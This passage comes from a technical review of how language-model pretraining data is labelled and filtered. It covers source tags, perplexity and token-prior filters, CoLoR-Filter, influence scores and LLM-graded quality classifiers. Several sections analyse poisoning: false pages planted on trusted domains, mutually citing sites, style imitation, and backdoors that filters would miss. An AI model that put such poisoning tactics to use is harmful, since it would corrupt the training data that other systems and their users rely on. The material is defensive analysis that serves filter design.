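With the fine quality score, as with the address, training on only 60 billion tokens matched standard training on 100 billion. Combining the two didn't help further. Quality scores had therefore failed earlier at least partly because they were too coarse. But fine topic labels also helped, and an address contains topic information as well as the name of a source. The domain name alone gave 47.2%, about half the gain of the full address. The rest of the address, which often summarises the page, gave 46.9% by itself. The model can also copy words from this part into its predictions, which the paper suggests is why addresses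 make the training loss fall faster.

The blank tokens were the same five new tokens in front of every document, so they carried no information. In the trained model, the attention to them (the weight that later positions gave them) still differed between high-, medium- and low-quality test documents. Fan and colleagues found no such clear separation by topic or format. So the model had developed some internal sign of quality without being given labels. The study did not measure whether the model learned less from the poor documents.

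In another variant, the quality score came after the document, and the model learned to predict fine-grained scores very accurately, in effect rating the text's quality. But the scores it learned from came from a classifier trained on Llama 3's ratings of educational value, so the model was reproducing an existing filter's scores.

Developers of large models have begun to use such labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model with 11 billion active parameters, describes putting the content type, language, domain and source in front of the pretraining text. It gives faster learning and easier prediction as the reasons, and doesn't mention protection against false text. *MAPLE* (2026) found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping web addresses in news data, partly because they reveal the country and the outlet. A model can use this information to choose between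 answers that are each correct in a different place, which again doesn't require judging reliability.

These studies of web text measured benchmark scores and training speed. None of them compared what a model learned from the same claim on a reliable site and on an unreliable one, so they only suggest that models use the reliability of sources. The closest evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions and one of the ten benchmarks that Gao and colleagues used. The model trained with web addresses scored 38.5% on it, compared with 35.2% for standard training. But standard training on 50% more data reached 37.8%, so most of the difference could come from faster learning in general.

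### Bad text with a good label, or with none

A tag that helps a model learn from a good source may also help it learn a falsehood planted there. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested something close to this by making the tags only partly reliable. When each tag was right half the time, the model relied on whether a statement agreed with the questions and answers rather than on the tags. More reliable tags had more influence. When the good tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed the false statements under it more than the true statements under the bad tag, even though the training answers contradicted the false ones.

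The same could happen on the web if an attacker places a false page, or even just a comment, on a site with a good record, because whatever visitors post appears under the site's domain. The page's full address would distinguish it from the rest of the site, but a new page has no record of its own, so the model would still have to rely on the domain or the text.

An attacker could also make a source seem reliable to a model. In the fine-tuning experiment, the model learned which tag was reliable from how well the tagged text agreed with other training data, and it had no other way to check the facts. Documents that repeat the same conspiracy theory also agree with one another, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that this apparent consistency could poison a model, deliberately or by accident. A group of new sites that cite each other's false claims might have the same effect, though the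 experiment did not test this. Li and colleagues propose that models come to favour newspaper and scientific styles because text in those styles also tends to agree with other data. If so, an attacker could give planted text more influence by imitating those styles.

Without a label, the model has to infer the source from the text. *Steerable by Design* (2026), a paper on controlling models through labels, writes the prediction as

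p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, source) × p(source | text)

where the sum runs over the possible sources. Suppose a reliable source gives the right answer 98% of the time and an unreliable one 40%. A model that puts 90% on the reliable source gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 92%. If a few sentences in the other source's style lower that 90% to 50%, the probability drops to 69%. Whoever writes the text can therefore change which source the model imitates. The formula describes prediction, so it does not settle how much a model would learn from an unlabelled false document during training. The unseen tag gives some reason for concern, because in the two-stage experiment the model learned more from an unknown source than from a reliable one.

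If the model receives the source as a separate input, the second factor drops out of the formula and imitation no longer changes the source. An address written as ordinary text at the top of a document offers less protection, since an attacker could type a false one into the page. *Steerable by Design* passes its labels through a separate encoder, so the text cannot alter them. That would prevent a forged label, but a page of false claims on a trusted site would still carry that site's label.

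## Scoring documents by how well another model predicts them

Source labels leave bad documents in the training set and rely on the model to use them differently. Developers more often remove bad documents before training. One way to find them is to score each document by an auxiliary model's loss, which measures how well that model predicts the text.

### Keeping a band of perplexity scores

In perplexity filtering, the developer trains a reference model or uses an existing one, computes its perplexity on every document, and ranks the documents by score. The developer then keeps one band of the ranking, which may hold the lowest scores, the highest scores, or those around the median. Keeping the middle half, for example, means dropping everything below the 25th percentile and above the 75th. The new model then trains on the documents that were kept.

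An early example is CCNet, a pipeline for cleaning Common Crawl that Wenzek and colleagues published in 2019. Its reference model was built with KenLM, a program that counts short word sequences and uses the counts to predict each word from the few before it. Such models don't need graphics chips (GPUs). *Rethinking KenLM* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) lists CCNet among several projects that trained KenLM on Wikipedia and treated high perplexity as a sign of poor text.

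Some later filters use a neural network trained on a random sample of the collection itself. Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) point out in *Perplexed by Perplexity* that this changes what the score means. Perplexity under a Wikipedia model measures how much a document resembles Wikipedia, while perplexity under a model trained on the collection measures how difficult the document is compared with the rest. It is not obvious which range of scores to keep, because a difficult document may be noise or may contain information the model lacks, and an easy one may be clearly written or boilerplate.

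### Which band works best

Marion, Üstün and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, tested this on 7.6 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that had already passed rule-based filters. They compared perplexity with two scores that take more compute. One, EL2N, measures how far a partly trained model's probabilities are from the actual next tokens. The other measures memorisation by giving a trained model the first 32 tokens of a passage and calculating the share of the next 32 that it reproduces exactly. For each score, they kept between 10% and 70% of the text, from the top, middle or bottom of the ranking, and trained 124-million-parameter models on it from scratch.

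Keeping documents from the middle band of perplexity worked best, and keeping those from the lowest band worked worst. With a 52-billion-parameter reference model, training on the middle half of the data lowered perplexity on held-out text by 0.97% compared with training on everything, and training on the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. Selecting documents by EL2N or memorisation did about as well as removing text at random. Every model trained on 33 billion tokens, so the smaller sets did not save training compute. A model with 30% of the data went through it about 14 times, compared with about four times for the full dataset.

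These gains are small, and they did not appear on other tasks. Marion and colleagues fine-tuned the models on six language tasks. Their results average 64.4% for the middle 30% by perplexity, 64.4% for a random 30%, 64.3% for the full data and 65.9% for the middle 30% by EL2N. Some of the tasks are noisy, so this does not show that EL2N is better, but perplexity leads only when success is also measured by perplexity.

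Running a 52-billion-parameter reference model over a web crawl takes a lot of compute. In tests by Marion and colleagues, a model of that size gave results 2.2% better than a reference model with 124 million parameters. Ankner and colleagues tested whether a small reference model could choose useful training data for much larger models. They trained one with 125 million parameters on 26 billion tokens, used it to score the rest of the collection, and trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the half they kept. They measured average accuracy on 33 question-answering tasks, rescaled so that random guessing scores zero.

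| Collection | Best half to keep | Gain, 1B model | Gain, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (16% general web text) | Highest perplexity | 1.89 points | 2.04 points |
| Dolma (81% Common Crawl) | Middle | 1.51 points | 0.59 points |

The 3-billion-parameter model matched the one trained on unfiltered data after 1.45 times fewer training steps on the Pile and 1.14 times fewer on Dolma, an earlier version of the collection behind Olmo 3. Ankner and colleagues found the best band by trying several with the smaller model. They have no theory that predicts the best band for a new collection, and a band that helps on one collection can do harm on another.

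The filter also changed the mix of sources. On the Pile, the share of general web text nearly doubled, while the shares of medical papers, physics and mathematics papers, and code each fell by at least two-thirds. Some of the gain may therefore come from a mix that better suits the test questions rather than from the removal of bad documents.

Filtering also made the 1-billion-parameter models worse at predicting held-out text from the original collections, even though their task scores rose. Lower test perplexity, the main evidence Marion and colleagues used, therefore does not reliably show whether a filter has helped.

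The gain from filtering Dolma fell from 1.51 to 0.84 points when the 1-billion-parameter model trained on five times as many tokens. Filtering also leaves less text, so training has to repeat it sooner. It helped only when training would have needed at most two passes over the unfiltered collection, or four passes over the half that remained after filtering.

### Where a single perplexity score fails

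The following scores are invented, but they show the difficulty.

| Document | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Row of question marks | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Casino advertisement | 2.3 | 10 |
| Article recommending a useless cure | 2.7 | 15 |
| Correct article on the same illness | 2.7 | 15 |
| Research paper on knot theory | 4.1 | 60 |
| Shuffled words | 7.6 | 2,000 |

A filter that drops everything above a perplexity of 50 removes the shuffled words, but also the research paper. Also dropping everything below 5 removes the question marks. The advertisement passes both limits because it is fluent and uses stock phrases, and no perplexity limit separates the two medical articles.

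A better reference model would help little in detecting the false article. Suppose the article has 1,000 tokens, of which ten state the false claim, and a well-informed model gives each of those ten an extra loss of 5. The average loss rises by only 0.05, and the perplexity goes from about 15 to 15.6. Ordinary differences in style change perplexity by much more. If the claim is common on the web, the reference model may also have learned to predict it, as Krestnikov's models did with a consistent false rule.

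A perplexity filter can discard specialist text as too hard to predict in one collection and too easy in another. The filter for the Pile kept the half with the highest perplexity and removed most of the papers and code, so much of that text must have been relatively easy to predict. The reference model had trained on many similar documents, and code and scientific papers contain a lot of standard phrasing.

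### A second model trained on bad text

Kim and colleagues address the fluent advertisement by adding a model of bad text. Their "Good" KenLM learned from scientific papers and textbooks, and their "Bad" KenLM from a million Twitter posts and 776,142 spam messages. The two models' perplexities are on different scales, so the method first standardises each one by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then combines them:

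score = 0.7 × (standardised Good perplexity) − 0.3 × (standardised Bad perplexity)

A low score means the Good model predicts the text well and the Bad model predicts it poorly. The next table uses invented values for four of the documents above.

| Document | Good | Bad | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casino advertisement | −0.5 | −1.5 | +0.10 |
| Research paper on knot theory | +0.6 | +1.8 | −0.12 |
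| Article recommending a useless cure | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.47 |
| Correct article on the same illness | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.47 |

The Good model alone ranks the advertisement ahead of the research paper. The combined score reverses that order because the paper resembles spam even less than it resembles a textbook. The false article still scores the same as the correct one.

Kim and colleagues scored 211 million documents from one crawl, kept the best-scoring 30%, and checked how many of the documents with a high "educational" score were among them. A KenLM trained on Wikipedia retained 55% of those documents, the Good KenLM 71%, and the Good and Bad KenLMs together 82%. A simple quality classifier trained on the same good and bad text retained 75%. Using two KenLMs instead of one raised the cost of scoring the whole crawl from $1.42 to $2.50.

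The educational scores came from another filter that takes more compute, so the test shows how well the pair can imitate that filter with less. Kim and colleagues did not train a language model on the filtered text. The choice of bad examples also matters. Adding hate speech lowered the figure, probably because it differs too much from ordinary web pages. The passages that the Good model had let through and the pair removed included a casino advertisement, but also a harmless family anecdote about a girl who tells "Pop" that she can manage without him. The pair removed the anecdote because the Bad model had learned informal writing as well as spam.

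### Word frequencies in place of a model

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, dispense with the reference model altogether. They count how often each token occurs in the collection, and use its share of all tokens as its prior, meaning the probability of the token when nothing is known about its context:

p(x) = occurrences of x / occurrences of all tokens

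Words such as "the" and "is" have a high prior probability p(x), and words such as "doorstep" have a much lower one. Normal prose mixes the two in fairly constant proportions. The filter computes the mean of log p(x) and the standard deviation of p(x) for each document, then drops the documents whose values are furthest from the collection's median. Filtering on the mean removes pages of blank lines, special characters or foreign text, and filtering on the standard deviation removes lists of nouns that never form a sentence.

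Seo and colleagues used different methods to select half of a 6-billion-token sample of Dolma, trained models on the selected data, and tested them on 20 benchmarks. The table gives results for models with 1.5 billion parameters, with scores again scaled so that random guessing gets zero. DSIR is an earlier method that picks documents whose words and word pairs resemble those of a reference collection, here Wikipedia and books.

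| How they chose the text | Time to filter | Average score | Symbolic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 5.78 | 13.22 |
| DSIR | 4 hours | 7.56 | 12.67 |
| Perplexity | 216 GPU hours | 8.22 | 7.91 |
| Token priors | 0.25 hours | 9.20 | 11.13 |

Token priors matched or beat perplexity on average, and they stayed ahead with a 3-billion-parameter model and twice as much training. Perplexity filtering cut the score on symbolic tasks, such as algorithms and arithmetic, by two fifths, which is consistent with the loss of code and technical papers that Ankner and colleagues observed.

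The paper claims that filtering with token priors is more than 1,000 times faster than perplexity filtering. Its figures give a ratio of about 860, which comes from dividing GPU hours by ordinary hours. The perplexity filter took 27 hours on eight GPUs, about 108 times as long as the 15 minutes for token priors. Training the reference model took 20 of those hours, which a developer with a ready-made model avoids. The remaining seven hours are still 28 times as long as token priors took, and they require GPUs.

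The filter is fast, but neither number depends on the order of the tokens, so a good article and the same article with its tokens shuffled get identical scores. The filter therefore cannot detect shuffled text, which perplexity detects easily. The filter also misses nonsense that has a normal balance of common and rare words, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge.

The filter can also discard languages that make up little of the corpus. When there was 1% as much Chinese text as English, the filter classed nearly all of the Chinese as noise. Above 20%, it treated Chinese documents much like others. Seo and colleagues consider this an advantage because a model learns little from a language it rarely encounters, but a developer who wants to support that language would have to exempt it from the filter. Adding text from the affected category before counting partly solves the problem. With program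 code added to the counts, the average score rose from 9.20 to 9.48 and the symbolic score from 11.13 to 12.22.

### Scoring documents for a target

The scores described so far treat quality as a property of the document. A developer may instead start from a target, such as novels or exam questions, and look for web text that helps a model with it. *CoLoR-Filter* (Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives a score for finding such text from Bayes' rule.

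Let D be a small sample of the target and S a set of documents chosen from the web. The aim is to choose S so that training on it makes D as probable as possible, or equivalently makes −log Pr(D | S) as small as possible. By Bayes' rule,

−log Pr(D | S) = −log Pr(S | D) + log Pr(S) − log Pr(D)

The last term is the same for every choice of S and drops out. The other two compare how probable the chosen text is for a learner that knows the target with how probable it is for one that doesn't. Computing them exactly would mean averaging over every possible setting of a model's parameters. Brandfonbrener and colleagues approximate each average with a single model. A general model trains on ordinary web text, and a copy of it trains further on D to become the tuned model. If the documents in S are treated as independent, the logarithms add up, and each document x gets its own score:

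score(x) = loss of the tuned model on x − loss of the general model on x

The filter keeps the documents with the lowest scores, which are those where tuning on the target data lowered the loss most or raised it least. Training a model on every candidate set would be impossible, so the derivation replaces that with two loss measurements per document.

Suppose the target is novels. With invented losses per token, the scores might be:

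| Document | General model | Tuned model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue from a short story | 3.4 | 3.1 | −0.3 |
| Research paper on knot theory | 4.1 | 4.3 | +0.2 |
| Casino advertisement | 2.3 | 2.9 | +0.6 |

A filter that favours low perplexity would choose the advertisement, which is the easiest text for both models to predict. Ranking by the difference between the two models' losses puts the dialogue first. If the target were mathematics questions instead, tuning might lower the loss on the research paper and raise it on the dialogue, which would change the ranking.

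The subtraction improved accuracy in tests by Brandfonbrener and colleagues. They selected text for eight sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on science and common sense, using 7.4 million tokens of training questions with their correct answers as the target, and tested on separate questions. Models with 150 million parameters averaged 49.1% when trained on text chosen by the difference score, 46.3% on random text and 46.0% on text chosen by the tuned model's loss alone. Training on eight times as much random text gave only 47.1%.

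In the main result, two 150-million-parameter models selected text from C4 for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. With novels and other books as the target, the larger model needed 25 times less data to match one trained on 25 billion randomly selected tokens. With the multiple-choice questions as the target, it needed 11 times less. The table shows how the score on the questions varied with the strictness of the filtering.

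| Text kept | Training tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25 billion | 53.1% |
| 1 document in 7 | 25 billion | 56.5% |
| 1 in 16 | 10 billion | 57.6% |
| 1 in 32 | 5 billion | 55.8% |
| 1 in 64 | 2.5 billion | 54.6% |

The two strictest filters left too little of C4 to give the best results here. But the 10 billion tokens left by keeping 1 in 16 gave better results than the 25 billion left by keeping 1 in 7, so adding weaker text to a good selection can make results worse.

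Less data does not mean an equal saving in compute, because the two small models have to score all the text the filter rejects. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give the total as

3m + 2τn + 3nL

Here m is the number of tokens used to train the general model, n is the number selected, and the filter examines τ tokens for each one it keeps. L is the compute needed to run the large model on a token, relative to that needed for a small model. The factor of 3 appears because training on a token takes about three times as much compute as running the model on it.

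With τ = 16, m = 3.1 billion, n = 1.5 billion and L = 5.5, the total for books is 82 billion units, about a fifth of the 412.5 billion for the random text. For the questions, the total falls by a factor of about 2.7. The 25-fold and 11-fold reductions in data come from τ = 64, where the same formula reduces the total by factors of only about 2.7 and 1.2. However, the scoring can run in parallel, and the selected text can be reused to train other models.

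The method also helps only when the target differs from the web text. When the target was a sample of C4 itself, the method did no better than random choice. This makes it a poor tool for general cleaning, though it did remove some junk. With books as the target, a sixteenth-century passage on fishing scored −0.35, among the best, and a page of question marks scored 5.45, among the worst. Presumably the general model had learned from web text to predict such pages, and tuning on books had made the copy worse at it.

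Selecting documents for certain tasks can fail to improve performance on others. At 150 million parameters, accuracy fell on two of the eight sets of questions, although results on those two were noisy. The larger model was also tested on six tasks that played no part in the selection. Compared with a model trained on ten times as much random text, it did better on three and worse on three.

### Measuring influence by training on a document

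CoLoR-Filter estimates indirectly whether a document would help. Influence-based selection takes a training step on the document and measures the result. With M as the current model, M′ as the model after one step on document x, and D as a set of test problems with answers,

influence(x) = loss of M on D − loss of M′ on D

If the loss on the problems is 1.200 before the step and 1.199 after it, the document's influence is +0.001. A harmful document raises the loss, so its influence is negative. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the influence is approximately the step size times the dot product of the document's gradient and the problems' gradient. The influence is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the same kind of agreement between statements and questions.

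In April 2026, Xing, Xie and colleagues applied influence-based data selection to code in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of code, then computed the influence of 20,000 new samples in ten languages on seven programming tasks. They continued training on either the better or the worse half of these samples. Over five repetitions, the better half gave higher scores on most tasks.

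This shows that the ranking contains useful information, but not how much a developer would gain by filtering, because the comparison did not include a random half or the full set. The problems used to measure influence also came from the benchmarks used for the final tests, and for three of the seven tasks they were largely the same problems. Brandfonbrener and colleagues avoided this overlap by testing on separate questions.

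The influence rankings changed during training. The rank correlation between scores at the 20 and 40 billion token checkpoints was 0.56, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.26 between 20 and 100 billion tokens and 0.69 between 80 and 100 billion, so the order became more stable late in training. Strongly harmful samples kept their status more consistently than helpful ones, which suggests that a filter could remove the worst text early and leave finer choices until later.

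The rankings of samples also differed between tasks. They were similar for versions of the same problems in Python, Java and C++, with correlations above 0.5. But the rankings for a data-science task had correlations of −0.11, −0.38 and −0.26 with those three, so some samples that helped with one kind of programming hurt another. Samples in the same language as a task were no better on average than samples in other languages, but their influence varied more, and they included both the most helpful and the most harmful samples.

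Xing and colleagues also compared influence with perplexity. On most tasks, samples with low or high perplexity helped more than those in the middle, the reverse of what Marion and colleagues found for web text. On the data-science task, samples with middling perplexity helped most. Perplexity is therefore a weak substitute for influence, at least for code.

Exact influence scores take too much compute to calculate for a whole training set. Each sample requires its own training step and an evaluation on up to about 1,300 problems, while CoLoR-Filter requires only two runs of a small model. Researchers usually measure influence for a few samples and train a small model to predict it for the rest. Xing and colleagues found that these predictions were inaccurate and led to worse data being selected.

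### Costs, targets and kinds of bad data

| Score | What the developer supplies | Work per document | Bad data it can detect | Bad data it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | A reference model | One run of the model | Random or shuffled text, extreme repetition | Fluent spam, falsehoods |
| Good and Bad KenLM | Samples of good and bad text | Two fast lookups | Text that resembles the bad samples | Falsehoods in a good style |
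| Token priors | Nothing beyond the collection | Counting | Symbols, blank pages, word lists | Shuffled text, fluent spam, falsehoods |
| CoLoR-Filter | A sample of the target | Two runs of a small model | Text far from the target | Falsehoods in the target's style |
| Influence | Problems with answers | A training step and a full evaluation | Text that worsens the answers | Harm outside the chosen problems |

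A developer who mainly wants to remove junk gets most of the benefit from the scores that take the least compute, provided that something else catches shuffled text. Removing low-value text requires deciding what is valuable. The KenLM pair and the quality classifiers that *DataComp-LM* compared with perplexity filters base this on examples of good and bad writing. CoLoR-Filter and influence base it on a target, so they don't select for anything the target leaves out.

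Falsehoods are the hardest case for all of these methods, and none of these studies planted false documents to see whether a filter would remove them. In principle, influence has the best chance of catching them, because if the problems include a question that a document answers wrongly, a training step on that document should raise the loss on the correct answer. But the developer needs to know in advance which facts are at risk, and a document with one false claim and much useful text could still have positive influence overall. Influence would also miss a planted backdoor that changed only the model's response to a phrase that appears in none of the problems.

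## Quality classifiers and language models used as graders

A quality classifier scores a document by comparing it with examples of good text, whereas most of the scores in the previous section depend on how well a model predicts the document. The classifier can be small enough to run over trillions of tokens. OpenAI used one to filter web pages for GPT-3 in 2020. Developers have since changed the examples, and some now have a large language model grade a sample of pages, then train the classifier on those grades.

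### Learning from good pages and ordinary pages

To train a quality classifier, the developer chooses a small set of good documents and draws a random sample from the collection that needs filtering. A program converts each document into numbers, using either the words it contains or an embedding model, which is a neural network that gives texts with similar content similar lists of numbers. The classifier then learns to output a score near 1 for documents from the good set and near 0 for documents from the random sample. The developer uses it to score the whole collection and keeps the highest-scoring documents, often the top 10%.

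Developers don't check that the random sample is bad, and it contains excellent pages as well as advertising. The classifier learns only which features are more common in the good set than in the random sample. Developers therefore express their idea of quality by choosing the good documents. As Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues report in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2026), Meta used Wikipedia as the good set for its first LLaMA models, and Google used Wikipedia and books for PaLM. OpenAI made the selection for GPT-3 partly random so that some lower-scoring documents were kept.

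### Seven filters under equal conditions

Studies of filters differ in their data, model sizes and training settings, which makes their results hard to compare. *DataComp-LM* kept all of these fixed and changed only the filter. It cleaned Common Crawl pages with the rules of RefinedWeb, an earlier web collection, and applied seven filters separately. It then trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens from each filtered set. The table gives average accuracy on the 22 tasks that give stable results in small models and on the full set of 53, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100.

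| Filter | What it favours | 22 tasks | 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the rules | – | 27.5 | 14.6 |
| PageRank | Pages that other pages are likely to link to | 26.1 | 12.9 |
| SemDedup | Documents unlike the others in content | 27.1 | 13.8 |
| Classifier on embeddings | Resemblance to a good set, by embedding | 27.2 | 14.0 |
| Ask-LLM | Documents that a prompted language model rates as helpful | 28.6 | 14.3 |
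| Perplexity | Text that a small model finds easy to predict | 29.0 | 15.0 |
| Top-k logits | Text where a small model has a few strong candidates for each word | 29.2 | 14.7 |
| fastText classifier | Resemblance to a good set, by words and word pairs | 30.2 | 15.4 |

The best-performing filter, fastText, is an open program that classifies a text from its words and word pairs. Although this method cannot capture a text's argument, it selected better training data than a language model used to grade the documents. Training on data selected by the embedding-based classifier gave a slightly lower score than training on unfiltered data. The team could not sufficiently explore how much scores vary between repeated runs, so the order of the three filters that scored between 28.6 and 29.2 is uncertain.

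The perplexity filter kept the documents with the lowest scores, although Marion and colleagues got their worst results from that group. Its reference model was trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, so low-scoring documents resembled those sources, which may explain why they worked better in this case.

The team then varied the examples of good text used to train the fastText classifier, and tested the choices with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 138 billion tokens. One option combined OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers written largely by language models, with highly rated posts from a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on school and university subjects, where guessing scores 25%.

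| Good set | Share of documents kept | 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Mix similar to GPT-3's | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |

RefinedWeb, with no quality classifier, scored 36.9 on the 22 tasks at this scale. Filtering for resemblance to Wikipedia therefore brought no visible gain, while the same program trained on a different set of good examples raised the score by about four points. Advice to train a quality classifier should specify which examples to use.

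The best examples were explanations and answers to questions, and most of the benchmarks consist of questions, so the filter might have let more test questions into the training data. The team removed passages that overlapped with MMLU and with HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Accuracy then rose from 51.8% to 52.7% on MMLU and from 77.9% to 78.4% on HellaSwag, so leaked questions did not explain those two results. The filter may still favour text in the style of the tests.

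Good filtering also made hand-picked sources less useful. When the team replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and Stack Exchange posts, the score rose by 2.2 points for C4 but fell by 1.2 points for the filtered collection. Most of this evidence is about language understanding, and models trained on the filtered collection did worse at code and mathematics.

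### Grades from a language model

A developer can describe a filtering criterion in words and have a large language model apply it. *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (2024) introduced Ask-LLM, the prompted filter in the comparison above, which asks a model whether a document would be useful for training and uses the probability of a "yes" as the score. In the paper's own tests, models trained on the selected data could beat models trained on all the data, even when the filter had removed 90% of the documents. QuRating (Wettig et al., 2024) asks a model which of two texts is better by a criterion such as educational value, then trains a smaller model on many such comparisons to score texts.

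The best-known collection of this kind is FineWeb-Edu. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how its team first built FineWeb, a set of 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls, and then selected the educational part. The team had Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5. The prompt builds the grade point by point:

- one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements
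- a second for touching on matters relevant to education, even if the text is superficial or disorganised
- a third for coherent text that introduces key concepts from a school curriculum
- a fourth for text like a textbook chapter, clear and with little irrelevant material
- a fifth for outstanding teaching material at primary or grade-school level

The model also had to justify its total score in up to 100 words. The team tried several prompts and found that adding up points worked best. They aimed the criteria at school level so that the model would not favour highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

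The prompt's criteria do not include factual accuracy. A well-organised lesson on a false law of physics meets all of them, and it would lose points only if the grader penalised the error without being instructed to.

Grading all of FineWeb this way would have taken too much compute. Reading 15 trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as training the 32-billion-parameter model in the first section. The team therefore trained a linear regression to predict the grades from the output of a small, frozen embedding model. Scoring the whole collection took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours.

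The team kept pages with a predicted grade of at least 3. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another training set built from FineWeb, this leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, while a threshold of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion. In tests with 1.71-billion-parameter models trained on 350 billion tokens, the selected pages raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The team chose 3 as a compromise because stricter filtering helped on knowledge tests like these but not on other tests such as HellaSwag.

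*DataComp-LM* offers a rough comparison with fastText. At 7 billion parameters and about 280 billion tokens, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9 on the 22 tasks and 37.3% on MMLU, while one trained on the fastText selection scored 48.9 and 50.8%. The two collections began with different pools of pages and different cleaning rules, so the gap is not due to the classifiers alone. Still, the result suggests that a good filter does not need grades from a large model.

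### How closely classifiers, graders and people agree

A small classifier only approximates its grader. The model card for Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* compares the two on 46,867 pages not used to train the classifier. The table groups the results by the threshold of 3.

| | Classifier keeps | Classifier drops |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 grade of 3 or more | 2,679 | 1,660 |
| Llama 3 grade below 3 | 834 | 41,694 |

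The classifier keeps 62% of the pages that Llama 3 graded 3 or higher, and 24% of the pages it keeps had a lower grade from Llama 3. Most of these errors are small. Of the 1,660 pages it wrongly drops, 1,473 had a grade of 3 from Llama 3 and a predicted grade of 2.

Hugging Face reports an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines the share of good pages the classifier finds with the share of the pages it selects that are good. From the table, F1 is 68% for the educational pages and 97% for the rest, so the published figure is probably the average of the two. The high score on the easy task of rejecting the large majority of pages raises that figure considerably.

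Hugging Face attributes most of the errors to noise in Llama 3's grades. That is plausible, but the comparison uses those grades as the correct answers, so it cannot distinguish the classifier's mistakes from Llama 3's. According to the model card, the classifier may also favour academic-looking text and do poorly on specialised or university-level material.

There is little evidence that a stronger grader, or one that agrees better with people, chooses better training data. In *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, a grader with only 60 million parameters outperformed most other selection methods. *DataComp-LM* found that human judgements of quality had only limited value for identifying good training data. If people are poor judges of what a model learns from, a grader that agrees with them perfectly could still be a poor filter.

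### Grading groups of similar pages

Training a small classifier is one way to extend a limited number of grades to a whole collection. In January 2026, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues proposed another in *TBDFILTERING*. Their method assumes that pages with similar content tend to have similar quality, so a few grades can be enough to decide whether to keep a whole group.

The method divides long documents into passages, computes an embedding for each, and arranges the passages in a tree. The top of the tree holds all the passages, and each level below splits them into smaller, more similar groups. Starting at the top, the method grades 100 random passages from a group. It keeps the whole group if the average grade is high enough and discards it if the average is low enough. If the average falls in between, it repeats the procedure for each subgroup. The method therefore does most of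 its grading in parts of the collection where good and bad passages are mixed.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that the method needs few grades if the tree contains a small number of fairly uniform groups. With quality measured from 0 to 1, a threshold T for keeping a group, and K groups at the end, the average quality of the kept text is at least

T − √( ln(1.3K/δ) / N )

with probability 1 − δ, where N is the number of passages graded per group. The procedure uses at most 2KN grades. For 1,000 groups, 100 grades per group and a 5% chance of failure, the subtracted margin is 0.32. In one of their two set-ups, the thresholds for discarding and keeping were 0.1 and 0.2, so the guarantee means little there. In practice they used a less cautious statistical estimate and relied on experiments.

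They trained Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens from the Pile, C4 or FineWeb, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader. Filtering raised benchmark scores by a relative 1% to 5% compared with random selection. The average gain across all eight reported benchmarks was 4.4% with the FineWeb-Edu prompt, 4.6% with a general prompt they wrote, and 1.3% with the existing FineWeb-Edu classifier.

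Busa-Fekete and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive because Llama 3 supplied the grades for the older classifier. Their C4 results are also puzzling because the models improved even though selecting 172 billion tokens from a collection listed at 173 billion would remove almost nothing. They do not say whether those models were trained repeatedly on a smaller selection.

The method graded fewer than 10% of the passages, but it may still have needed far more grades than the 460,000 the FineWeb-Edu team used. The paper gives no exact count. C4 alone has 394 million passages, and a tenth of that is about 39 million.

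The general prompt lists misinformation, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience as signs of low quality. It gives a weight of 40 to language, 40 to informational value and 20 to safety and reliability, so a grader that applied the weights literally would still give a fluent, informative page with a false claim 4 out of 5. The tree makes this protection weaker, because each page takes its score from its group. A false article about a vaccine would probably share a group with accurate articles about vaccines, and the method would keep it along with them. The paper did not test this case.

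### What a quality score measures

Nait Saada and colleagues show that a quality classifier does not always select web pages that resemble the good text it is meant to match, and that training on the good text itself is not always better than training on the selected pages. Developers often assume both when they describe a classifier as a substitute for good text that they do not have enough of.

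If the classifier learns perfectly, its score for a document x is

s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

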